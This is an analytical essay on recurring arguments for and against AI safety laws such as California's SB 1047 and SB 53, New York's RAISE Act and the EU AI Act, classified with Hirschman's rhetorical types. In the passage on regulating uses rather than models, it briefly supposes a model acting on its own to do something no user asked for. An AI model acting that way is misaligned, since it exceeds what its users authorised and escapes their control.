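# Stock arguments for and against AI safety regulation, and how well they have predicted what happened

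## The laws in dispute and a vocabulary for the arguments

AI safety regulation legally requires developers of artificial intelligence to reduce, or at least disclose, the risk that their systems will cause serious harm. Legislators in the United States and Europe began to pursue it seriously after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Both sides have since relied on a small set of arguments, most of them familiar from older disputes over cars, drugs and chemicals. Opponents of a rule argue that it will slow innovation, drive companies elsewhere, protect large firms from small ones and address dangers that nobody has yet observed. Supporters reply that serious harm is near, that voluntary promises fail, that other hazardous industries already have safety rules and that a government that waits for proof will act too late.

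A stock argument is one that recurs in almost the same form across disputes. Each of the stock arguments above includes a forecast about costs, departures or accidents, so the record of earlier rules and of the first AI laws can support or undermine it. "Opponents" and "supporters" mean those who oppose or support a particular rule, because the same company can oppose one rule and support another. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, but in June 2026 it proposed writing that bill's milder successor into federal law.

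Most of the laws concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators set a threshold for the computing power used in training, often combined with one for the developer's revenue or the model's cost. American bills usually set the computing threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), the figure that President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made the reference point.

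### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of these bills to reach a governor. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety and security protocol and build a way to shut down every copy it controlled. The central clause barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage; and harms of similar gravity.

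The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and a report to the state attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, the Senate gave final approval the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill went further than European law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International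 Studies, a Washington think tank, experts said even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome.

Wiener came back with a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted text, on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, obliges them to:

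- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, review it every year, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- give employees who work on safety an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

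Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

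SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53, and it also worked differently. It would have set an outer limit on what a developer could release. SB 53 sets no such limit. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and breaks the law if it fails to publish them, misstates them or departs from them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law makes companies produce the evidence later rules will need, because acting early may lock in bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed.

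Lawmakers scaled back even this version before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments meant to answer opponents removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The number of companies such thresholds cover is partly guesswork, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations, from two developers, OpenAI and xAI. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among a "handful" of companies covered by New York's identical thresholds. Neither count includes small start-ups.

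New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It now has SB 53's thresholds and most of its structure. It differs from SB 53 in its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, its new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules, and its lack of protection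 for whistleblowers.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its reporting deadlines match California's, but it also requires developers to submit their safety practices to an independent auditor. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction does so; California and New York only require companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and the annual audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The three state laws also have some free-market support. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point"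 for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The European Union and Washington

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, is much broader. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The general-purpose rules began to apply on August 2, 2025. By CSIS's account, models above about 10^23 operations need technical documentation and a copyright policy. Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the European AI Office designates, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and covers societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that the American laws leave out. Epoch AI's May 2026 list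 had around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which are in the European top tier but outside SB 53.

The other dispute in the United States is over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Its advocates say the alternative is a patchwork of differing state rules. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also set up a litigation task force and threatened states with the loss of some federal funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect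 three weeks later.

By mid-2026 the argument had shifted towards what a federal law should contain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act whose frontier provisions closely follow the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2 proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the content of the state laws and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In October, Londono (2026) argued for a single preemptive statute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. He called a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". There was still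 no federal law in mid-November, when he wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

### Hirschman's types

The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the best-known classification of stock arguments in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found three arguments recurring in two centuries of writing against the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state.

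**Perversity** is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses. In the early nineteenth century, critics of England's Poor Laws, which gave relief to the destitute, argued that relief encouraged idleness and so increased poverty. Hirschman found Charles Murray making essentially the same case against American welfare programmes in the 1980s.

**Futility** is the claim that a reform will change nothing that matters. The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto held that universal suffrage would leave power where it had always been, with a small ruling minority.

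**Jeopardy** is the claim that a reform, however attractive, will endanger something valuable that society already has. In the 1860s the British Liberal politician Robert Lowe opposed giving working men the vote because he thought it would endanger the country's existing liberties and good government.

Hirschman observed that perversity and futility are hard to reconcile, because perversity assumes a society that reacts strongly to every intervention and futility assumes one that hardly reacts at all. Complaints about AI laws show the same tension. An opponent who calls SB 53 a paperwork exercise, because large developers already publish safety frameworks, has to explain how it could also cripple them.

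Hirschman also devoted a chapter to reformers' stock arguments. The **synergy illusion** is the belief that a new reform and existing achievements will always strengthen each other, the reverse of jeopardy. The **imminent-danger** argument is that failing to act will bring disaster, which reverses jeopardy in another way. The **history-on-one's-side** argument is that the change is coming anyway and resistance is useless, which reverses futility. The classic example is Marxists' confidence that capitalism would inevitably end.

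Hirschman acknowledged that a recurring argument can still be true. Some reforms have backfired, some have achieved nothing and some have damaged earlier achievements. He objected that people make these arguments by habit, with little regard for the case at hand. A listener therefore learns very little from hearing a stock argument, since the people making it would probably have done so whatever the facts. Only the outcomes of comparable rules can show whether to believe it.

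Several AI arguments fit Hirschman's scheme easily. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", which is a mild form of the perversity argument. Other arguments fit badly. The opponents of reform he describes usually accept its aim and dispute its consequences, whereas critics who call AI risk speculative, meaning possible but not yet observed, dispute the need for reform at all.

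Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it governs, resembles one futility argument that Albert Hirschman discussed, the claim that programmes for the poor end up benefiting the middle class. But a captured rule is not always futile, because it can entrench large firms and still make their products safer. Supporters of regulation also use the capture argument when they blame industry for weak rules.

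The capital flight argument is that a place's rules will drive companies, investment or skilled people to competing places. It resembles the futility argument if the risky work simply continues elsewhere, and the jeopardy argument if the place loses a valued industry. It comes more from another of Hirschman's books, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which treats leaving, and the threat of leaving, as a form of pressure.

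| Argument about AI safety rules | Usual side | Hirschman's type |
|---|---|---|
| Rules create false reassurance or hand the lead to less careful developers | Opponents | Perversity |
| Rules miss the dangerous models, or repeat what developers already do | Opponents | Futility |
| Rules slow innovation and cost the country its technical lead | Opponents | Jeopardy |
| A patchwork of state laws will break up the national market | Opponents | Jeopardy, loosely |
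| Serious harm is near, and waiting will be too late | Supporters | Imminent danger |
| Safety rules build the public trust that AI needs | Supporters | Synergy illusion |
| Other hazardous industries all came under safety rules | Supporters | History on one's side, loosely |
| Voluntary promises fail | Supporters | None: a forecast about company conduct |
| Rules protect large firms (regulatory capture) | Mostly opponents | None: concerns who benefits |
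| The risks are speculative | Opponents | None: denies the need for reform |
| Companies and investment will leave (capital flight) | Opponents | None: concerns rivalry between places |

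## The case against AI safety rules, as opponents make it

Opponents of AI safety rules made their fullest case during the fight over SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Venture capital firms, start-ups, Google, Meta, trade associations and free-market think tanks all wrote to Wiener or his colleagues, sometimes in the same words. In June the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy" and undermine American leadership in AI. In August NVCA (2024), the American venture capital trade association, sent Wiener the identical sentence.

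Opponents made nine main arguments. Five concern what a rule would cost, and four hold that it would achieve little.

### What the rules would cost

**Harm to innovation.** An early version of SB 1047 required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, how much harm their models might cause. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued that nobody can measure this precisely, so an executive who left out an unlikely disaster might face prosecution. The firm expected "a chilling effect on AI developers". It also expected lawyers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to regulators.

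In a letter organised by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, about 140 start-ups argued that liability for unforeseen misuse "could stifle innovation and discourage investment in AI research", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. They also claimed that developers could go to jail, which Wiener called false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* describes this and other disputes over the bill's contents. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as The Nation (2024) reported.

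Supporters answered that the $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up. Opponents had a good reply, which The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) sets out. A rule could still hurt companies it did not cover, because small companies build on models that large ones release for free. Meta argued that developers would release fewer of these models if they were held responsible for what others did with the code.

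Andreessen Horowitz contrasted large software companies, which have "armies of lawyers", with start-ups, which spend most of their money on computing power and would have to hire outside counsel to comply. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) applied the argument to state laws, warning that AI policy could fragment into "50 competing regimes". On this view, each law may be cheap to obey, but the costs add up. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), conservative and free-market groups asked Congress to preempt the states temporarily while it worked out a lasting national law.

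**Capital flight.** Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Andreessen Horowitz noted that companies including Tesla, HP and Apple had already moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere, and that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023. Those facts predate any AI safety law, so they reflect California's general business climate and are only indirect evidence about AI rules.

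Andreessen Horowitz also read the bill as binding only developers inside California, who could escape it by moving. The threat to leave is most credible against such a rule. If a rule covers everyone who sells into a market, a company gains nothing by moving, but it can still withhold its product. The firm noted that Apple and Meta had just decided to keep some AI models out of the European Union. Wiener replied that technology companies had also forecast an exodus before California's 2018 privacy law.

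**Losing to China.** Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six leading open models were already Chinese, by a ranking he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, so Stoica's forecast of what would happen if it passed can't be tested.

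Opponents also object to AI safety rules on safety grounds. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that a pause or ban would increase the risk it was meant to reduce, because it would restrain well-meaning companies and give rogue states and terrorists the upper hand.

**Protection of large firms.** In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". He expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions, such as which expenses count towards the $100 million training cost. Broughel drew on older economic research finding that occupational licences keep newcomers out of a trade and often do little for quality. He suspected that AI licensing proposals were meant to weaken competition from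 free, open models.

When Broughel wrote, he could point out that Microsoft wanted a licensing agency for advanced AI and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something similar. These requests show that some large firms wanted a rule, but not why they wanted it.

### Why the rules would achieve little

**Speculative risk.** Midha dismissed fears of catastrophe as "largely science fiction and theoretical". Broughel argues more carefully, asking lawmakers to take the steps that American agencies are supposed to take for any rule: show that a problem exists, define the outcome wanted, list alternatives and rank them. People are tempted to skip the first step when considering existential risk, because even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to justify any expense. Philosophers call this trap Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades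 a victim to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Broughel would require evidence that the danger is real and that the proposed rule would reduce it.

He adds that caution also harms people. European restrictions on genetically modified crops helped delay golden rice, a variety engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by up to ten years on some estimates.

Broughel then compares prevention (rules set in advance) with resilience (markets and adaptation) in eight scenarios, which vary in how dangerous advanced AI is and how feasible a remedy would be. Resilience wins in four and neither approach clearly wins in the other four, so he makes resilience the default. But counting scenarios doesn't account for how likely each one is. Resilience wins only where there is no real danger or no remedy could work. In the case that matters most to supporters of regulation, an existential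 danger that policy can avert cheaply, he leaves the choice open because he thinks prevention might backfire.

He says he would support strict rules against harms that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible", such as those from software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. His position therefore depends on evidence about what models can do and on his expectation that early signs of trouble would come before a catastrophe.

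**Existing law is enough.** Andreessen Horowitz listed federal statutes that already punish people who make weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons, or who mount large cyberattacks, and argued that a further AI law would bring "little marginal benefit". In 2026 a commentator at the Cato Institute welcomed the Trump administration's reminder that there is "no AI exception to existing law", since state attorneys general can already use statutes on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection. These laws mostly operate after the fact. A ban on building bioweapons does not require a developer to find out whether its model would help someone build one, so the argument relies on the threat of punishment to make companies careful.

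Some opponents argue that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or sell motors too weak to be useful. In February 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce made the same argument about engines in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*. It wanted the state to require good practices, prohibit certain applications and punish "bad actors".

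The analogy works well when an identifiable person chooses the harmful use, but less well when someone steals a model before its release or a model acting on its own does something no user asked for.

**Rules that soon go out of date.** Andreessen Horowitz noted that export controls in the 1990s restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone. It expected SB 1047 to become outdated in the same way, because the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's thresholds, 3×10^25 operations, while none had sixteen months earlier. The firm called it "a virtual certainty" that the law would soon cover many start-ups.

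Midha also expected the threshold to "quickly expand to cover many more models", because as algorithms improve, a model needs less computing power to match today's best. But better algorithms let a capable model stay below a fixed threshold, so the law would miss dangerous models instead of catching harmless ones. Newsom raised the worry about missed models in his veto message, and the Chamber of Commerce called the bill "both overly broad and too narrow". The two problems need opposite fixes, so it matters which one occurs. By CSIS's count, few models had crossed the 10^26 threshold by May 2026.

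The table sets out the forecast that each argument implies.

| Opponents' argument | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Harm to innovation | Covered developers release fewer models and raise less money than similar developers elsewhere; free public releases fall most |
| Compliance cost and patchwork | Compliance takes a large share of a developer's budget, and the share grows with each state that legislates |
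| Capital flight | Companies, investors or staff leave at a higher rate than before the rule, or companies withhold products |
| Losing to China | Chinese models gain on American ones faster than they would have without the rule |
| Protection of large firms | Fewer newcomers enter, incumbents gain market share, and incumbents lobby for the rule |
| Speculative risk | The feared harms do not occur, or give warning early enough for lawmakers to respond |
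| Existing law is enough | Prosecutors and courts can deal with the AI harms that do occur under older statutes |
| Regulate uses, not models | Rules on particular uses prevent as much harm as rules on models, at lower cost |
| Rules go out of date | Within a few years the threshold covers many small developers, or misses dangerous models |

### How the case changed by 2026

In January 2025, free-market groups largely advised Congress to do nothing new. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025) told members to "resist calls for sweeping AI legislation" and to create no new agency. It added that heavy-handed rules might discourage companies from taking their own safety measures. Congress seemed receptive. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasted that year's mood with the "far more fear-based" debate of 2023, when senators had discussed licences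 and a new regulator.

Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after the announcement, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

Opponents adjusted their arguments. Londono, the Cato analyst who had called a state patchwork self-defeating, cited the prospect of stronger models as a reason for restraint. He wrote in a *Washington Examiner* commentary that an administration that abandoned its light-touch approach now would probably impose "even harsher regulations once more powerful models arrive". Jennifer Huddleston (2026) restated the case against alarm for Cato in September, in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*. She claimed that "we've found better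 solutions to the concerns" than shutting down innovation, and so conceded more than Midha, who had called the concerns non-existent.

By November, Londono was recommending legislation to the incoming Congress. He saw a chance for "sensible, light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" without giving up innovation. Cato and its allies now argue less about whether the risk exists and more about which government should write the rules and how strict they should be. Their forecasts about cost and innovation have changed least.

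### How the arguments support and contradict one another

The five arguments about cost depend heavily on one premise, that compliance is expensive for developers. If it is, start-ups struggle, incumbents gain, some companies leave and foreign rivals catch up. All five arguments weaken if compliance turns out to be cheap, so a legislator who hears them from five organisations has much less than five independent pieces of evidence. Liability is a partial exception, since the fear of a lawsuit with unlimited damages can deter a company that would find the paperwork trivial.

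Other combinations of arguments are harder to reconcile. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill's benefits were "essentially nil" and its burdens "tremendous". A rule can be both useless and burdensome, for example if it makes careful companies fill in forms and never reaches careless ones. But some opponents also say that leading developers already test their models voluntarily. If so, most of the burden must come from liability, audits or the shutdown requirement.

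The claim that large firms wanted SB 1047 also fits poorly with the claim that it would drive them out. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress predicted that other states would fill the void left by California, but also quoted an opponent who called the bill a "play for regulatory capture" by big companies. Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. A legislative analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and Meta as having concerns. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic's position therefore gave the capture argument some support, but the positions of most other developers contradicted it.

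In one interview, Midha described AI models as "no different than databases" and said that slowing their development amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves". These claims are hard to reconcile, because databases rarely decide the balance of power between countries. The more weight opponents give to the race with China, the more powerful they must assume the technology is, and the harder it becomes for them to call its dangers imaginary.

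The argument for relying on existing law is also in tension with the fear of a patchwork of state rules, because state laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already differ and companies operate under them.

Some of these conflicts arise only because members of a coalition don't have to agree with each other. A Chamber of Commerce economist and an open-source programmer can oppose the same bill for incompatible reasons, and one of them may be right. Contradictions within one letter or interview are better evidence that someone is collecting objections without checking whether they are consistent.

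### Which arguments opponents use most

The best available count comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). The researchers listed 27 mechanisms by which companies influence regulation, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four policy events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article, and the team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms in total.

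They also recorded the arguments, or "narratives", in the 100 articles and found at least one in 49. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. National interest, which includes warnings about losing an AI race, ranked third. The complaint that rules are inconsistent or fragmented appeared in only seven, and the proposal to let the technology mature before regulating it appeared in even fewer.

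The ranking is rough, and only one article separates first place from second. The 25 hand-picked articles used most of these arguments about twice as often as the Reuters sample, where 13 percent of articles made the innovation claim and 11 percent the red tape claim. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. The articles also cover privacy, copyright and antitrust, and they end in March 2025, before the main fights over preemption, so they probably understate how often opponents now complain of a patchwork.

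Birhane and colleagues treated these arguments as rationalisations for corporate influence and did not ask whether any of them was correct. They also did not count supporters' arguments in the same way.

Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded the transcripts of six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. The largest group of witnesses came from technology companies. Leach found three recurring themes: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it so that it reflects American values. Senators adopted the industry's phrases. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

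At the first hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for "precision regulation" of specific uses of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators not to burden small companies and open-source work.

Leach points out that witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that all but the lightest rules would stall it. An opponent can reconcile the two by saying that AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, and that only America's lead is fragile. The argument then depends entirely on foreign competition. Leach read the transcripts alone and chose representative passages, so her study shows which themes were present but not how common each was. R Street's analysts remember the first of these hearings mainly for its calls for aggressive regulation. Both accounts can be accurate, because several witnesses praised the technology and asked for rules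 in the same testimony.

### The tobacco and climate comparisons

Researchers had classified industry arguments against regulation long before the debate over AI rules. In a 2014 review of how tobacco companies resisted limits on marketing, Savell and colleagues found four kinds of argument: the rule will have harmful unintended consequences, it breaks existing law, it is unnecessary, and the evidence for it is insufficient. The letters against SB 1047 contain a version of each. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states.

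Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore built on this work in 2016 with their "policy dystopia model". In their account, tobacco companies tell one overarching story, in which a proposed health measure leads to policy failure and widespread economic and social damage. The companies inflate the costs, say they will fall on sympathetic groups such as small shopkeepers, and deny the health benefits. The warnings about AI start-ups have the same structure. The tobacco industry's argument about smuggling also resembles the argument about China in the AI debate. In both cases, opponents of regulation argue that if lawful companies face restrictions, less scrupulous suppliers will serve the market.

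*Discourses of Climate Delay* (Lamb and colleagues, 2020) classifies a different kind of resistance, from people who accept that climate change is real but argue for doing little or for waiting. Its twelve discourses fall into four groups: shifting responsibility to others, promoting solutions that change little, stressing the downsides of action, and surrender. The "free rider" excuse, that other countries will profit if ours cuts emissions, matches the argument about China. "No sticks, just carrots" matches the preference for voluntary commitments, and the claim that change is impossible matches the argument that the genie is out of the bottle. This scheme fits Cato's position in 2026 better than the tobacco one, since Cato's analysts now accept that there are concerns to address but dispute how to address them.

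The comparison with AI is limited because scientists had established the harms of smoking and greenhouse gases before these researchers classified the arguments against action, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about how large the danger is. Some recurring arguments are also true, as Hirschman allowed. For example, cigarette smuggling exists, and some countries free-ride on others' emissions cuts. The tobacco and climate classifications offer the least guidance on the argument that rules go out of date, because cigarettes and coal plants change slowly while frontier models change every few months.

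## The case for AI safety rules, as supporters make it

Supporters argue that AI is advancing so quickly that lawmakers must start before the danger is obvious. Opponents cite the same speed to argue that AI will outgrow any rule written today. Supporters set out most of their case during the fight over SB 1047, in Wiener's open letters and in statements by scientists. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist.

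### A danger that could outrun the law

The four professors warned that AI could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons, and that some catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades", though they admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He described the harms his bill addressed as catastrophic "though not necessarily existential", so a reader can take them seriously without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models.

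Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months. It reported that in a year the best models had gone from solving 2 percent to 49 percent of SWE-bench, a test made up of real software problems. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, they had risen from 39 to 77 percent in ten months, close to the human experts' 81 percent. Anthropic conceded that its models helped a would-be weapon maker only slightly more than existing software and the internet did, but said this advantage was growing rapidly.

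Test scores are indirect evidence of danger. They are less direct in biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, than in hacking, where finding a flaw and exploiting it take the same ability. Anthropic's deadline expired in April 2026, the month it announced Mythos. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "the risks are clearly here".

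Supporters also argue that irreversible harm justifies acting before anyone has proof. In the *Fortune* commentary *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) gave the example of an openly released model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model.

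The strength of this argument depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a rule costs developers $50 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the rule pays for itself only when the yearly chance of disaster is at least 10 percent. If it would do $100 billion of damage, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Bengio and his co-signers called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, but gave no figure. Opponents can also reply that rules are hard to reverse, and Amodei accepts that companies can revise a voluntary policy far more easily than legislators can revise a statute.

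The argument that regulators who wait will act too late has an academic version, the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. Wiener told Lofgren that if lawmakers insisted on waiting for completely clear standards, they would never legislate. Anthropic warned that delay would produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" after something went wrong. The Cato analyst Londono also fears such regulation but sees that as a reason for restraint.

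The dilemma is a reason for caution as well as haste, and supporters have disagreed about which should take priority. Bengio and his co-signers wanted binding safety duties in 2024. Amodei writes that detailed legislation at that time ran a high risk of missing the real dangers. Citing Anthropic's own safety policy, he says that with a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort could easily go to things that turn out to matter little. He therefore backed disclosure laws until 2026, when he began asking for mandatory testing by outside evaluators and government power to block releases.

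### Companies in a race, and the promises they make

Suppose two developers would each like to spend an extra month testing a new model, but whichever one waits alone will lose customers to the other. Neither waits, although each would prefer that both did. A law that binds them both lets each wait without losing customers to the other. Bengio made this argument when he said that legal duties would "level the competitive playing field". Wiener's office used nearly the same phrase about SB 53.

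The argument is strongest when safety work is expensive and rivals are close behind. Anthropic weakened the argument by reporting that companies can follow a policy like its own and remain competitive. The argument also depends on a common rule covering the main competitors. Bengio and his co-signers replied that SB 1047 would cover every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that the rules in Europe and China were stricter. The experts CSIS consulted disagreed about Europe.

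Supporters argue that voluntary promises can fall short even when companies make them in good faith. In a July 2024 letter to the bill's critics, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Senator Scott Wiener argued that commitments may shift "as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". After the veto, he called them unenforceable and said they "rarely work out well for the public" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Anthropic made the more modest argument that outsiders cannot check whether a company is following its own safety policy. That supports a disclosure law even if every company is keeping its word.

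In his CalMatters essay *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, accused Google and Meta of making grand safety promises and then fighting the bill that would write those promises into law. He treats this as proof of bad faith, but a company can intend to keep a promise and still object to being sued over it.

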